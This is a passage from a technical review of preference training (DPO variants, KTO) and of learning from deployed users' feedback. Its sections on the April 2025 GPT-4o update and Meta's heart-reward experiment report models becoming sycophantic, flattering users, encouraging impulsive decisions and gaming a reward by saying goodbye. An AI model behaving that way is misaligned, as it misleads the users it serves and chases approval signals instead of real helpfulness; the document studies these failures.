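Collecting more comparisons won't necessarily fix the problem. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers and unlimited comparisons. DPO moves a simple model towards the right answer, towards the wrong one, or not at all, depending on how often each pair appears in the data.

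### When is displacement harmless?

Displacement is common, and it can continue for as long as training does. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an extreme run in which GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, trained on the same 100 pairs a thousand times. The average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for the chosen answers and from −259 to −437 for the rejected ones. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that also takes images as input.

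In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (February 2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of Reddit summaries and tracked the probability of individual summaries over four epochs, or full passes through the data. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in every later one. After one epoch, the model's output showed little sign of a problem, since GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time. After four epochs, GPT-4 preferred them 34.7% of the time.

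DPO can improve a model despite displacement because much of the lost probability may come from a few words. When Im and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the log-probabilities of most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the token that lost the most in each answer typically fell by about 10. One such token would account for the whole drop from −50 to −60 in the example above. The model may have stopped using one unusual word, while the rest of the answer remains about as likely as before.

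Displacement is therefore least worrying when a prompt has many good answers, as most requests for writing or advice do. Razin and colleagues also expect it to be mostly benign in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well. Displacement is riskier when only a narrow kind of answer is acceptable, such as when the model should refuse a request.

### Changing the loss

The simplest remedy is to add a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, as in the second row of the table, but its weight is hard to choose. Cho and colleagues show that with $\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 1, the imitation term pushes up the chosen answer's probability at least ten times as hard as DPO does. DPO's push fades as the gap widens, so training becomes more and more like plain imitation. A variant called DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen answer's probability falls below its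 starting value, but a large enough fall in the rejected answer's probability can still outweigh the penalty.

Both remedies can also hurt ordinary performance. In Im and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, plain DPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 18.8% to 21.7%, while DPO-Positive lowered it to 15.9% and adding imitation to 4.1%. The researchers' own method, which penalises any change in the combined probability of the two answers, averaged per token, reached 25.0%. With this method, B could rise to 0.5 and A fall to 0.2 in the three-answer example, leaving C at 0.3.

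A model can lose other skills even when the chosen answers stay about as likely as before. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on preferences about financial filings, with an added term that trained it to imitate the chosen answers. Their probabilities stayed roughly level, and at least 96% of the growth in the gap between chosen and rejected answers came from the rejected answers becoming less likely. Yuan ran the training eight times and tested three skills. Accuracy at extracting details from filings barely changed, and accuracy at writing structured commands fell by 3.5 points, but accuracy at sorting requests into five categories fell from 93.8% to 63.6%. The preference data had no examples of the sorting task, and the model sometimes invented categories such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Yuan didn't run the same training without the imitation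 term, so the study can't show whether that term reduced the damage or contributed to it.

Yang and colleagues weaken the push on the rejected answer by multiplying its implied reward by a number below 1. This makes the chosen answers more likely than under DPO, but the model ranks slightly fewer pairs correctly, so they recommend a number close to 1.

Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO limits how much suppressing the rejected answer can lower the loss. It replaces that answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and starting probabilities. If the two are weighted equally, the mixture can't fall below half the starting probability, even when the current probability reaches zero. For a single pair, the chosen answer then keeps at least half its starting probability, provided that every training step lowers the loss.

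The next table applies these losses to the example at the start of the section. A loss favours the change if its value is lower than before training.

| Loss | Before training | Chosen −60, rejected −80 | Chosen −40, rejected −60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| DPO plus imitation, weight 1 | 50.69 | 60.15 | 40.15 |
| DPO-Shift, half weight on the rejected answer | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
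| Bounded-DPO, equal mixture | 0.69 | 1.26 | 0.30 |

Only plain DPO treats the two outcomes as equally good. DPO-Shift also rewards both, but it gives a larger reward when the chosen answer becomes more likely.

Pipano and colleagues explain why the Kullback-Leibler penalty on drift, which DPO inherits from RLHF, doesn't stop the chosen answer from becoming less likely. Let $t$ be an answer's current probability divided by its starting probability. Each answer contributes to the penalty in proportion to $t\log t$, which is 0 when the probability hasn't changed and falls to a minimum of −0.37 at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. Summed over all possible answers, the penalty is still lowest when nothing changes, because some probabilities must rise when others fall. But they prove that the DPO loss is equally consistent with a penalty that covers only the answers in the dataset. Under that penalty,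 the best model typically cuts the probability of both answers to 37% of their starting values or less.

SquaredPO instead uses $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest when the probability hasn't changed. The implied reward becomes $\beta(\log t)/t$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a chosen answer whose log-probability falls by 2 gets a reward of −1.48 instead of −0.2, and a rejected answer whose log-probability falls by 4 gets −21.8 instead of −0.4. This is usually enough to bring the loss close to zero, so training stops changing the probabilities much earlier.

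With SquaredPO, only 4.21% of the summaries that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it, compared with 99.63% with DPO. SquaredPO also avoided DPO's later decline. But its win rate after four epochs was 51.0%, barely better than the original model, and DPO did slightly better after one epoch. On this evidence, SquaredPO does more to prevent damage from long training than to improve the result.

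### Is the chosen answer better than the model's own?

All of these remedies assume that the chosen answer should stay likely. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue that whether it should depends on the model being trained. If the chosen answer deserves 8 out of 10 and the rejected one 6, a model that usually writes answers worth 9 should learn why the chosen one is better without becoming more likely to write either. This situation is common with public datasets. Models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback, which may also be why imitation did so badly in Im and colleagues' tests.

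Anchored preference optimization (APO) therefore has two versions. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, their losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and suits pairs whose chosen answer is better than the model's own. APO-down lowers both probabilities, the rejected answer's further, and suits pairs whose chosen answer is worse than the model's own. In the opening example, APO-zero's loss is −0.21 if both probabilities fall and −0.42 if the chosen answer's rises, so training with it favors the rise. APO-down's loss is −0.59 if both fall and −0.13 if the chosen answer's rises, so training with it favors the fall.

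The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of pairs with the same 32,000 prompts and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows the average change in its score, in percentage points, over 18 checkpoints.

| Source of the pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers | −0.7 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| The model's own answers | +0.6 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
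| The model's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it | −1.7 | +2.9 | −5.2 |
| The model's answer and a new one by GPT-4 Turbo | −6.9 | −2.7 | −12.5 |

The first and third rows fit the theory. APO-down did best when weaker models had written most of the chosen answers, and APO-zero did best when a stronger model had improved them. A second version of the test had the same winners in the first three rows. In the last row, all three losses made the model worse, although the chosen answers came from a stronger model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think this is because the two answers differed in many irrelevant ways, and the model learns from any difference it can.

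The revised pairs had the most wording in common of the four sets, and they helped only with APO-zero, which explicitly raises the probability of the chosen answer. With DPO, the same pairs lowered the average score, which is consistent with the finding that training on similar answers is risky. A small, relevant difference can be useful for training if the loss also keeps the better answer likely.

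To pick the right version, a developer has to know how the chosen answer compares with what the model would write itself, and the preference label doesn't show this. The researchers suggest scoring each pair with a reward model before training and choosing a loss for each pair, but they haven't tested this.

### Fresh pairs and stale ones

A stored dataset can't correct an answer that becomes common only during training. If the probability of answer C rises from 0.3 to 0.7, a judge can reject C when it appears in new samples from the model, but the stored comparison covers only A and B. Pairs written by the model itself also become outdated as the model changes. Razin and colleagues used refusal pairs generated by the same models they were training, but the pairs were generated before training started and didn't prevent the harm.

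Pairs written by other models can cause a different problem. According to *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), DPO may stall if the model initially assigns very low probability to the chosen answers. The paper proposes first training the model to imitate those answers, to make them more likely.

But the model's own answers aren't always the better choice. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models on either their own answers or other models' answers from UltraFeedback. The same reward model labelled all the pairs. The table shows the change in the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval after one round.

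| Model | Win rate before | Own answers | Other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | +9.5 | +3.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | +5.6 | +12.7 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | −1.6 | +0.2 |

Zephyr, which had been through supervised training but not preference training, gained more from other models' answers than from its own. In a second round, its own answers helped more, adding 12.5 points compared with 3.0 from other models' answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples of what people prefer, and later needs good answers close to its own. This fits the results for Llama and Zephyr, but Phi-2 hardly improved with either kind of data in the first round.

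The choice of pairs also matters. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) compared two ways of drawing a pair from six stored answers, taking either the best and the worst or two at random. In several cases DPO did better with the random pairs, even though the answers in them were closer in quality.

Keeping the pairs up to date throughout training means paying for new judgments repeatedly. Pan and colleagues describe a cheaper compromise, in which a developer generates one batch of answers from the current model before training and mixes the resulting pairs with older data. Even one new batch is expensive when experts judge it, so frequent updates are realistic mainly when an AI judge or a reward model labels the pairs.

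## What feedback do deployed products collect, and what happens when models are trained on it?

Chatbot users usually see one answer to each prompt. If it helps, they use it and leave. If it doesn't, they may complain, rephrase the question, edit the text themselves or give up. Products can log many of these actions, but the actions seldom show how the answer compares with another answer to the same prompt, which is what developers pay annotators to judge.

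Deliberate ratings are rare. Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages receive one. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers who used Cider Chat, a coding assistant in the company's own code editor. Over nine weeks, the developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

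People reveal more in their next message than in thumbs ratings. Nam and colleagues had an AI model classify the tone of each message that followed an answer. About 7% of all turns had a negative tone and 1% a positive one, which together is 13 times the share of turns that received a thumbs rating. A developer who types "Thanks, that fixed the build error" gives useful feedback without having to stop and rate the answer.

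Large products can collect a lot of feedback even if users rate few messages. If users gave hearts to 0.1% of messages, a company whose chatbot sends 100 million messages a day would collect 100,000 hearts a day without paying anyone for them, which is more than the number of pairs in UltraFeedback.

### What does silence mean?

Almost every answer gets no reaction, and the silence could mean that the user was satisfied, annoyed or simply busy. Counting the reactions doesn't settle it. Let $q$ be the share of answers that satisfy users, $r_+$ the probability that a satisfied user clicks thumbs-up, and $r_-$ the probability that a dissatisfied user clicks thumbs-down. Then

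$$\text{thumbs-up rate} = q\,r_+, \qquad \text{thumbs-down rate} = (1-q)\,r_-$$

There are two equations and three unknowns. For example, if 0.1% of answers get a thumbs-up and 0.2% get a thumbs-down, all three rows below fit those rates exactly.

| Answers that satisfy users | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50% | 0.25% |
| 33% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
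| 80% | 0.125% | 1.00% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because people are more inclined to react when something goes wrong. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) describe a product whose feedback was 34% positive, although they estimate, without labels for every answer, that 83% of answers were satisfactory. If both figures are right, dissatisfied users were about 9.5 times as likely to react as satisfied ones.

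The two Cisco researchers tested a correction on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's scores in place of users' true opinions and a program to decide who reacted. The raw average of the feedback was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their method, which groups conversations by topic and weights each topic by its share of all traffic, reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points. But it relied on rough information about how reaction rates vary, and similar methods without that information were off by 22 to 33 points. A more accurate average also doesn't correct the individual labels a model would train on.

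User behaviour can be as ambiguous as a lack of feedback. In Cider Chat, conversations with a negative tone ran to about 10 turns, compared with 4 for neutral ones, presumably because developers kept asking for corrections. By contrast, Meta counts a reply within ten minutes as a good sign in its work on chatbot characters for entertainment and companionship (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). Model developers therefore need to know what users came for before treating continued conversation as praise.

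### Training on Love reactions

Han and colleagues ran the largest published test of user reactions as a training signal. They chose heart reactions partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of answers with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation may arise because people who already liked the chatbot both gave more hearts and returned more often.

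The researchers then built a dataset of one million messages, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. They labelled a message 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, so the zeros include good answers that users didn't mark. Because hearts are so rare, they oversampled messages with hearts until these made up 10% of the data.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to predict whether a message would get a heart. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when Meta tested those versions on users.

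The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training favoured the one with the highest reward, with the usual penalty for drift. One of the three rewards was based on hearts. The other two, for helpfulness and safety, came from reward models trained on annotators' pairwise preferences, and their weights were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers varied the weight on hearts, then randomly assigned users to the three resulting models, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

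| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Training on hearts increased them by 28%, or about 280 more per million prompts, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. The smaller gain is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent. One enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, so a calculation by user would probably give a wider interval.

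The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the score comes from a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose zero is arbitrary. The gaps in score are more informative. The moderate model's gap of 0.07 would mean that annotators prefer the baseline's answer 52% of the time, and the aggressive model's gap of 0.25 would mean they prefer it 56% of the time. So by the annotators' standards, the moderate model lost very little helpfulness and the aggressive one lost a noticeable amount.

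#### Why the model kept saying goodbye

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The data attaches each heart to a single message, even if the user meant it for the whole conversation. The trained models learned to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and when a user typed gibberish, the aggressive model repeatedly wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye.

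Otherwise, the main change was a more cheerful tone. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave correct refusals lower scores because users rarely respond positively to refusals. Han and colleagues concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for tone and style.

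Live tests couldn't show whether people were better off, because the main measure of success was the heart reaction that the training had rewarded. More hearts at the end of shorter conversations might even mean that people use the chatbot less. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, which should still allow a "bye" when the user is actually leaving, but they haven't tested this.

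#### How much does the missing second answer matter?

An appendix to the same paper tests the effect of losing the pairing separately from the other problems of user feedback. The researchers took Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness comparisons, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if it had been chosen and 0 if it had been rejected. They trained one reward model on these single answers and another on the original pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then tested how well each model picked the better of two answers in held-out pairs.

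The model trained on single answers was only about 3% less accurate than the one trained on pairs, although it was trained on half as many answers. The gap shrank during training and was marginal after 100,000 examples. So a reward model can learn to rank answers without being trained on side-by-side comparisons, at least on ordinary chat.

But these labels were far cleaner than a product's. Every answer had a label, good and bad answers were equally common, and each label came from an annotator who had read both answers. In a product, a heart comes from a user who saw one answer and happened to react. The experiment shows that removing the second answer does little harm, but it doesn't measure what a developer loses by replacing annotators with users.

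### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

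OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The company still considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users can favour agreeable answers, and that probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

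Besides using thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the update changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, memory made the sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that it did so in general.

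Meta's results make this explanation plausible, since giving hearts more weight lowered scores from the reward models trained on annotators' judgments. But OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave its reward signals or a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs data. Its account links user feedback to the damage but doesn't show how much of it the feedback caused.

The checks before release also failed. None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, and its other automated tests gave good results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small number of users in a trial seemed to like it, and the company sided with the users. These trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage and side-by-side choices between answers. If people's approval is biased towards flattery, a developer who uses that approval for both training and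 testing will mistake the bias for an improvement.

That list includes comparisons, so asking users to compare answers evidently doesn't prevent flattery. Paying annotators doesn't prevent it either. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's pairwise data, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Some researchers have found sycophancy in models before any preference training, though others could not reproduce this in OpenAI's base models.

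Still, annotators have advantages over users who rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Their guidelines can tell them to check facts and disregard flattery, and they often judge other people's conversations. Users have no guidelines, and any flattery in the responses they rate is directed at them.

### What can a developer learn from a reply?

Unlike a thumbs-down, a complaint can show what needs fixing, but complaints are hard to identify automatically. When two of the Cider Chat researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, the automatic labels matched theirs 75% of the time. The tone of developers' messages was also only weakly correlated (0.15) with whether they used the tool again in the following weeks, accounting for about 2% of the variation.

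Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used a broader definition of feedback that includes rephrasing the request or asking for clarification. They examined two public collections of conversations: WildChat, from a free chatbot that people used for everyday tasks, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, from Chatbot Arena, where people mostly came to test models. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

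Praise was a poor guide to quality. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because users tended to thank a model for answering requests it should have refused. These prompts were the best written in WildChat but the worst written in the Chatbot Arena data, where many were attempts to get past a model's safety training. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reinforce good work in WildChat but misbehaviour in the Chatbot Arena data.

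The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in several ways. One method, KTO, used only the good or bad label on each answer. The others trained the models to imitate new answers from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, which was given either the original prompt or the user's complaint as well. The table shows the results for WildChat on two benchmarks, both graded by GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 short, hand-written questions, and WildBench has longer, harder ones from real users.

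| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna / Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna / Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 / 3.09 | 26.0 / −19.0 |
| Good and bad labels only | 6.15 / 5.08 | 24.3 / 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 / 5.96 | 28.7 / 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 / 5.77 | 28.0 / 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 / 6.32 | 23.4 / 31.8 |

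Training on the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the hard ones. On WildBench, training on the stronger model's answers to random prompts worked better than using the feedback. The researchers suggest that WildBench's requests are already precise, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely.

Labelling errors may partly explain the disappointing results. GPT-4o-mini identified the feedback used in these experiments. On the hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

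#### Do AI judges overlook the improvement?

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) argues in reply that user feedback does improve answers, but that AI judges fail to detect the improvement.

The researchers took answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model insert an error into each one in four different ways. In one example, the model changed a database instruction so that it would have deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without simulated feedback that explained the fix. They repeated the exercise with 1,000 complaints from real conversations, and an AI judge checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint.

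| Problems resolved | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Inserted errors, Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Next they looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the one made without it had not. A judge comparing the two should always pick the revision made with feedback. For real complaints, Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the judge, picked it 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the revisions and 54% when Qwen did. The revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes, which the judge apparently favored. Liu and colleagues also used AI judges, so their training results may understate how useful the complaints were.

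The evidence is much firmer for the inserted errors than for the real complaints. When people rechecked a sample of the verdicts on whether a problem was resolved, agreement was high for inserted errors (kappa 0.81) and low for real complaints (0.24). A model that has read a complaint will also more easily pass a test of whether it dealt with that complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues only had models revise answers. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but haven't shown it.

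A smaller test in the same paper indicates how much is lost when a complaint shrinks to a click.

| What the model was told | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 49% |
| The answer is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What is wrong with it | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

The feedback in the second row is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, and it produced only about a third of the benefit of a full explanation. Some explanations are also unsuitable for training. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan is adding a preference rather than pointing out a fault. The researchers' filter classified only 48% of the real complaints as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

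### Mouse movements and eye movements

Clicks give search engines a great deal of feedback, but people seldom click anything in a chatbot's answer. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading behaviour could replace clicks. Workers recruited on Mechanical Turk chose a topic, asked at least three questions about it and rated the answers. A website recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used the webcam to estimate where each person was looking. The final dataset covers 59 workers and 1,336 tasks. In 695 of these tasks, the worker saw two answers side by side and said which was better.

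Reward models given only the text predicted these choices 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The answers came from good models and the workers knew little about the topics, so the text gave little indication of which answer they would choose. A simple classifier that also used how long workers had spent on each answer and how far down they had read was right 64% of the time. That figure is probably a little high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the test examples. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61%.

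They then trained eight small models with DPO on the predicted preferences. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers out of 10 before and after.

| Source of the preferences | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
| The workers' own choices | 0.11 |
| Predictions from text | 0.12 |
| Predictions from eye and mouse movements | 0.19 |
| Predictions from mouse movements, without eyes | 0.35 |

Eye tracking made the classifier more accurate but the trained models worse, perhaps because webcam estimates are noisy. Surprisingly, training on predictions of people's choices helped more than training on their actual choices. The researchers attribute this to the confidence level that came with each prediction, which let training concentrate on the clear cases. The workers' actual choices had no confidence level, and training on them used a slightly different loss, so the two results are not fully comparable.

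On 30 prompts, human raters liked the model trained on eye and mouse data more than its starting point, but liked the model trained on text predictions less than its starting point. The AI judge had scored both models as improving by the same amount. However, the human check used very few prompts, and the raters agreed only weakly with one another.

A developer using this method still needs comparisons, because the classifier learned from explicit choices between two answers. The classifier also needs fresh recordings of people reading whenever the model writes new answers. Chang and colleagues warn that results like theirs could encourage companies to track people's movements without consent.

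### Comparisons from real users

Products can collect pairwise preferences by showing users two answers, as OpenAI does in its trials. Public arenas do this on a much larger scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* describes 128,287 comparisons in which people wrote a prompt, read two replies, and voted for one, called a tie or rejected both. Most chatbot use doesn't produce paired feedback, but this reflects how companies design their products more than any inability of users to compare answers.

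It is difficult to persuade busy people to judge model outputs. *Copilot Arena*, which asked programmers to compare code suggestions in their own editors, reports serving more than 4.5 million suggestions and collecting just over 11,000 judgments, about one for every 400 suggestions.

Many of the votes that do arrive need filtering. In December 2024, Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, launched a site where people ask for a web application, try two versions and choose one. The site had 103,096 votes when Arena published an analysis, but a large share came from people who clicked sample prompts on the front page. Removing duplicates left 61,473. Of all votes, 18% were for "both bad", often because the code didn't run.

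Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, used 6,858 comparisons from the site's successor, all from July 2026. To get into the dataset, a comparison had to pass these filters:

- The user picked a winner.
- Both websites used the same software template and built successfully.
- The code of the two differed by more than 5%.
- The user spent between one and ten minutes on them before voting.
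- The user was not in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein or an unknown country.

These users spent an average of 230 seconds before each vote, or about 440 hours in total. At the $120 an hour that recruiters were offering software engineers, that time would cost nearly $8 per pair. Instead of paying them, Arena gives users free access to models, and it has to generate two complete websites, averaging almost 2,000 lines of code each, for every vote.

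Reward models trained on 20,160 earlier comparisons from the same site predicted about 70% of the votes. One of them scored websites using recordings of a program clicking through each one. Using this reward model to train a 9-billion-parameter model to build websites raised its win rate against the starting model by 6.7 percentage points, according to an AI judge and counting only websites that worked.

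The filters had removed every website that failed to build, so the reward model's training data contained none. The researchers had to add penalties by hand, such as −4.5 for a failed build. Developers who discard ties and failures to get clean pairs also lose evidence of what users find unacceptable.

Chatbot Arena's voters also differ somewhat from the users of an ordinary product. They come to try out models, and in the Arena conversations that Liu and colleagues studied, they wrote shorter prompts than WildChat's users and set more odd or poorly defined tasks. They are real people asking their own questions, but a company with a medical or legal product would still need feedback from its own customers.

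### Users' conversations, annotators' choices

Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of a model that Meta developed for chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Many of the prompts came from users' conversations, filtered for privacy and safety. No single character could account for more than 3% of the sample, and at least 10% of the sample had to be first turns of conversations. Trained annotators ranked alternative replies. The team dropped pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour replies for their length or emojis.

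These pairwise preferences provided the main reward. The team also trained models to predict five kinds of user signal, including hearts, thumbs and written comments, but found the data noisy even after extensive filtering. It used only two of these signals, thumbs-up and whether the user kept talking, and only to help choose example answers for the model to imitate.

In week-long trials, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. The trials tested whole versions, so they don't measure how much the annotators' preference pairs contributed. Flattery can also increase engagement. The company had millions of users and strong reason to train on their reactions directly, but it still paid people to compare answers. Nie and colleagues call the use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

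## Can a model learn from single labelled answers instead of pairs?

A company with a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't train on it with DPO, whose loss needs two answers to the same prompt. Simply training the model to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely soon ruins it. Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *As Simple as Fine-Tuning* that when training lowers a word's probability with the ordinary log-probability loss, the gradient on the word's score grows as the probability falls. Its size is 0.5 at a probability of 50% and 0.95 at 5%.

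DPO avoids this because its updates shrink as the gap between the two answers' scores widens. A loss for single answers needs another way to limit the updates.

### How KTO replaces the second answer

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) compares each answer with a reference point instead of a second answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues took the idea from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people judge uncertain outcomes. People see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and they feel losses more strongly. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with gambles, the median person weighted a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain.

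Like DPO, KTO starts from $\log\rho_\theta(x,y)$, the logarithm of the factor by which an answer's probability has changed since training began. It then subtracts a reference point, $z_0$, which measures how far the model has moved in general. In theory, $z_0$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model, which is the average of $\log\rho_\theta$ over the model's own answers.

Generating new answers to measure this would be slow, so KTO estimates it from a batch of $m$ training examples. It matches each prompt with the next example's answer (and the last prompt with the first answer) and takes the average:

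$$\hat z_0 = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\rho_\theta(x_i, y_{i+1})\Big)$$

In a batch of four, the egg question might be paired with an answer about tax returns. If the four mismatched values are 4, 1, 3 and 0, the estimate is their average, 2. The researchers use mismatched answers because the matched ones are often unusually good or bad, so their probabilities have changed more than is typical. The estimate is biased, but it requires only one extra pass through the model.

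Write $s = \beta\,(\log\rho_\theta(x,y) - \hat z_0)$ for an answer's position relative to the reference point. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(s) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(-s) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad answers count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies. Both are 1 by default. If a dataset has ten bad answers for every good one, the researchers recommend a $\lambda_U$ of 1 and a $\lambda_D$ of 10 to 15, so that the good answers have 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. Loss aversion, which inspired the method, would instead give bad answers more weight. The researchers suggest doing that when the priority is to avoid harm, such as toxic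 output.

#### Two updates

Suppose an annotator has marked answer A to the egg question as good and answer B as bad. Partway through training, A's log-probability is 5 higher than at the start and B's is 8 lower. The reference point is 2, $\beta$ is 0.1 and both weights are 1.

KTO moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises A's log-probability or lowers B's, with a strength of

$$\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(s)\,\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)$$

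The learning rate and the model also affect how far the log-probability moves. The last two rows assume it moves by 40 times this strength.

| | A (good) | B (bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability so far | 5 | −8 |
| Position $s$ | 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3 | 0.1 × (−8 − 2) = −1.0 |
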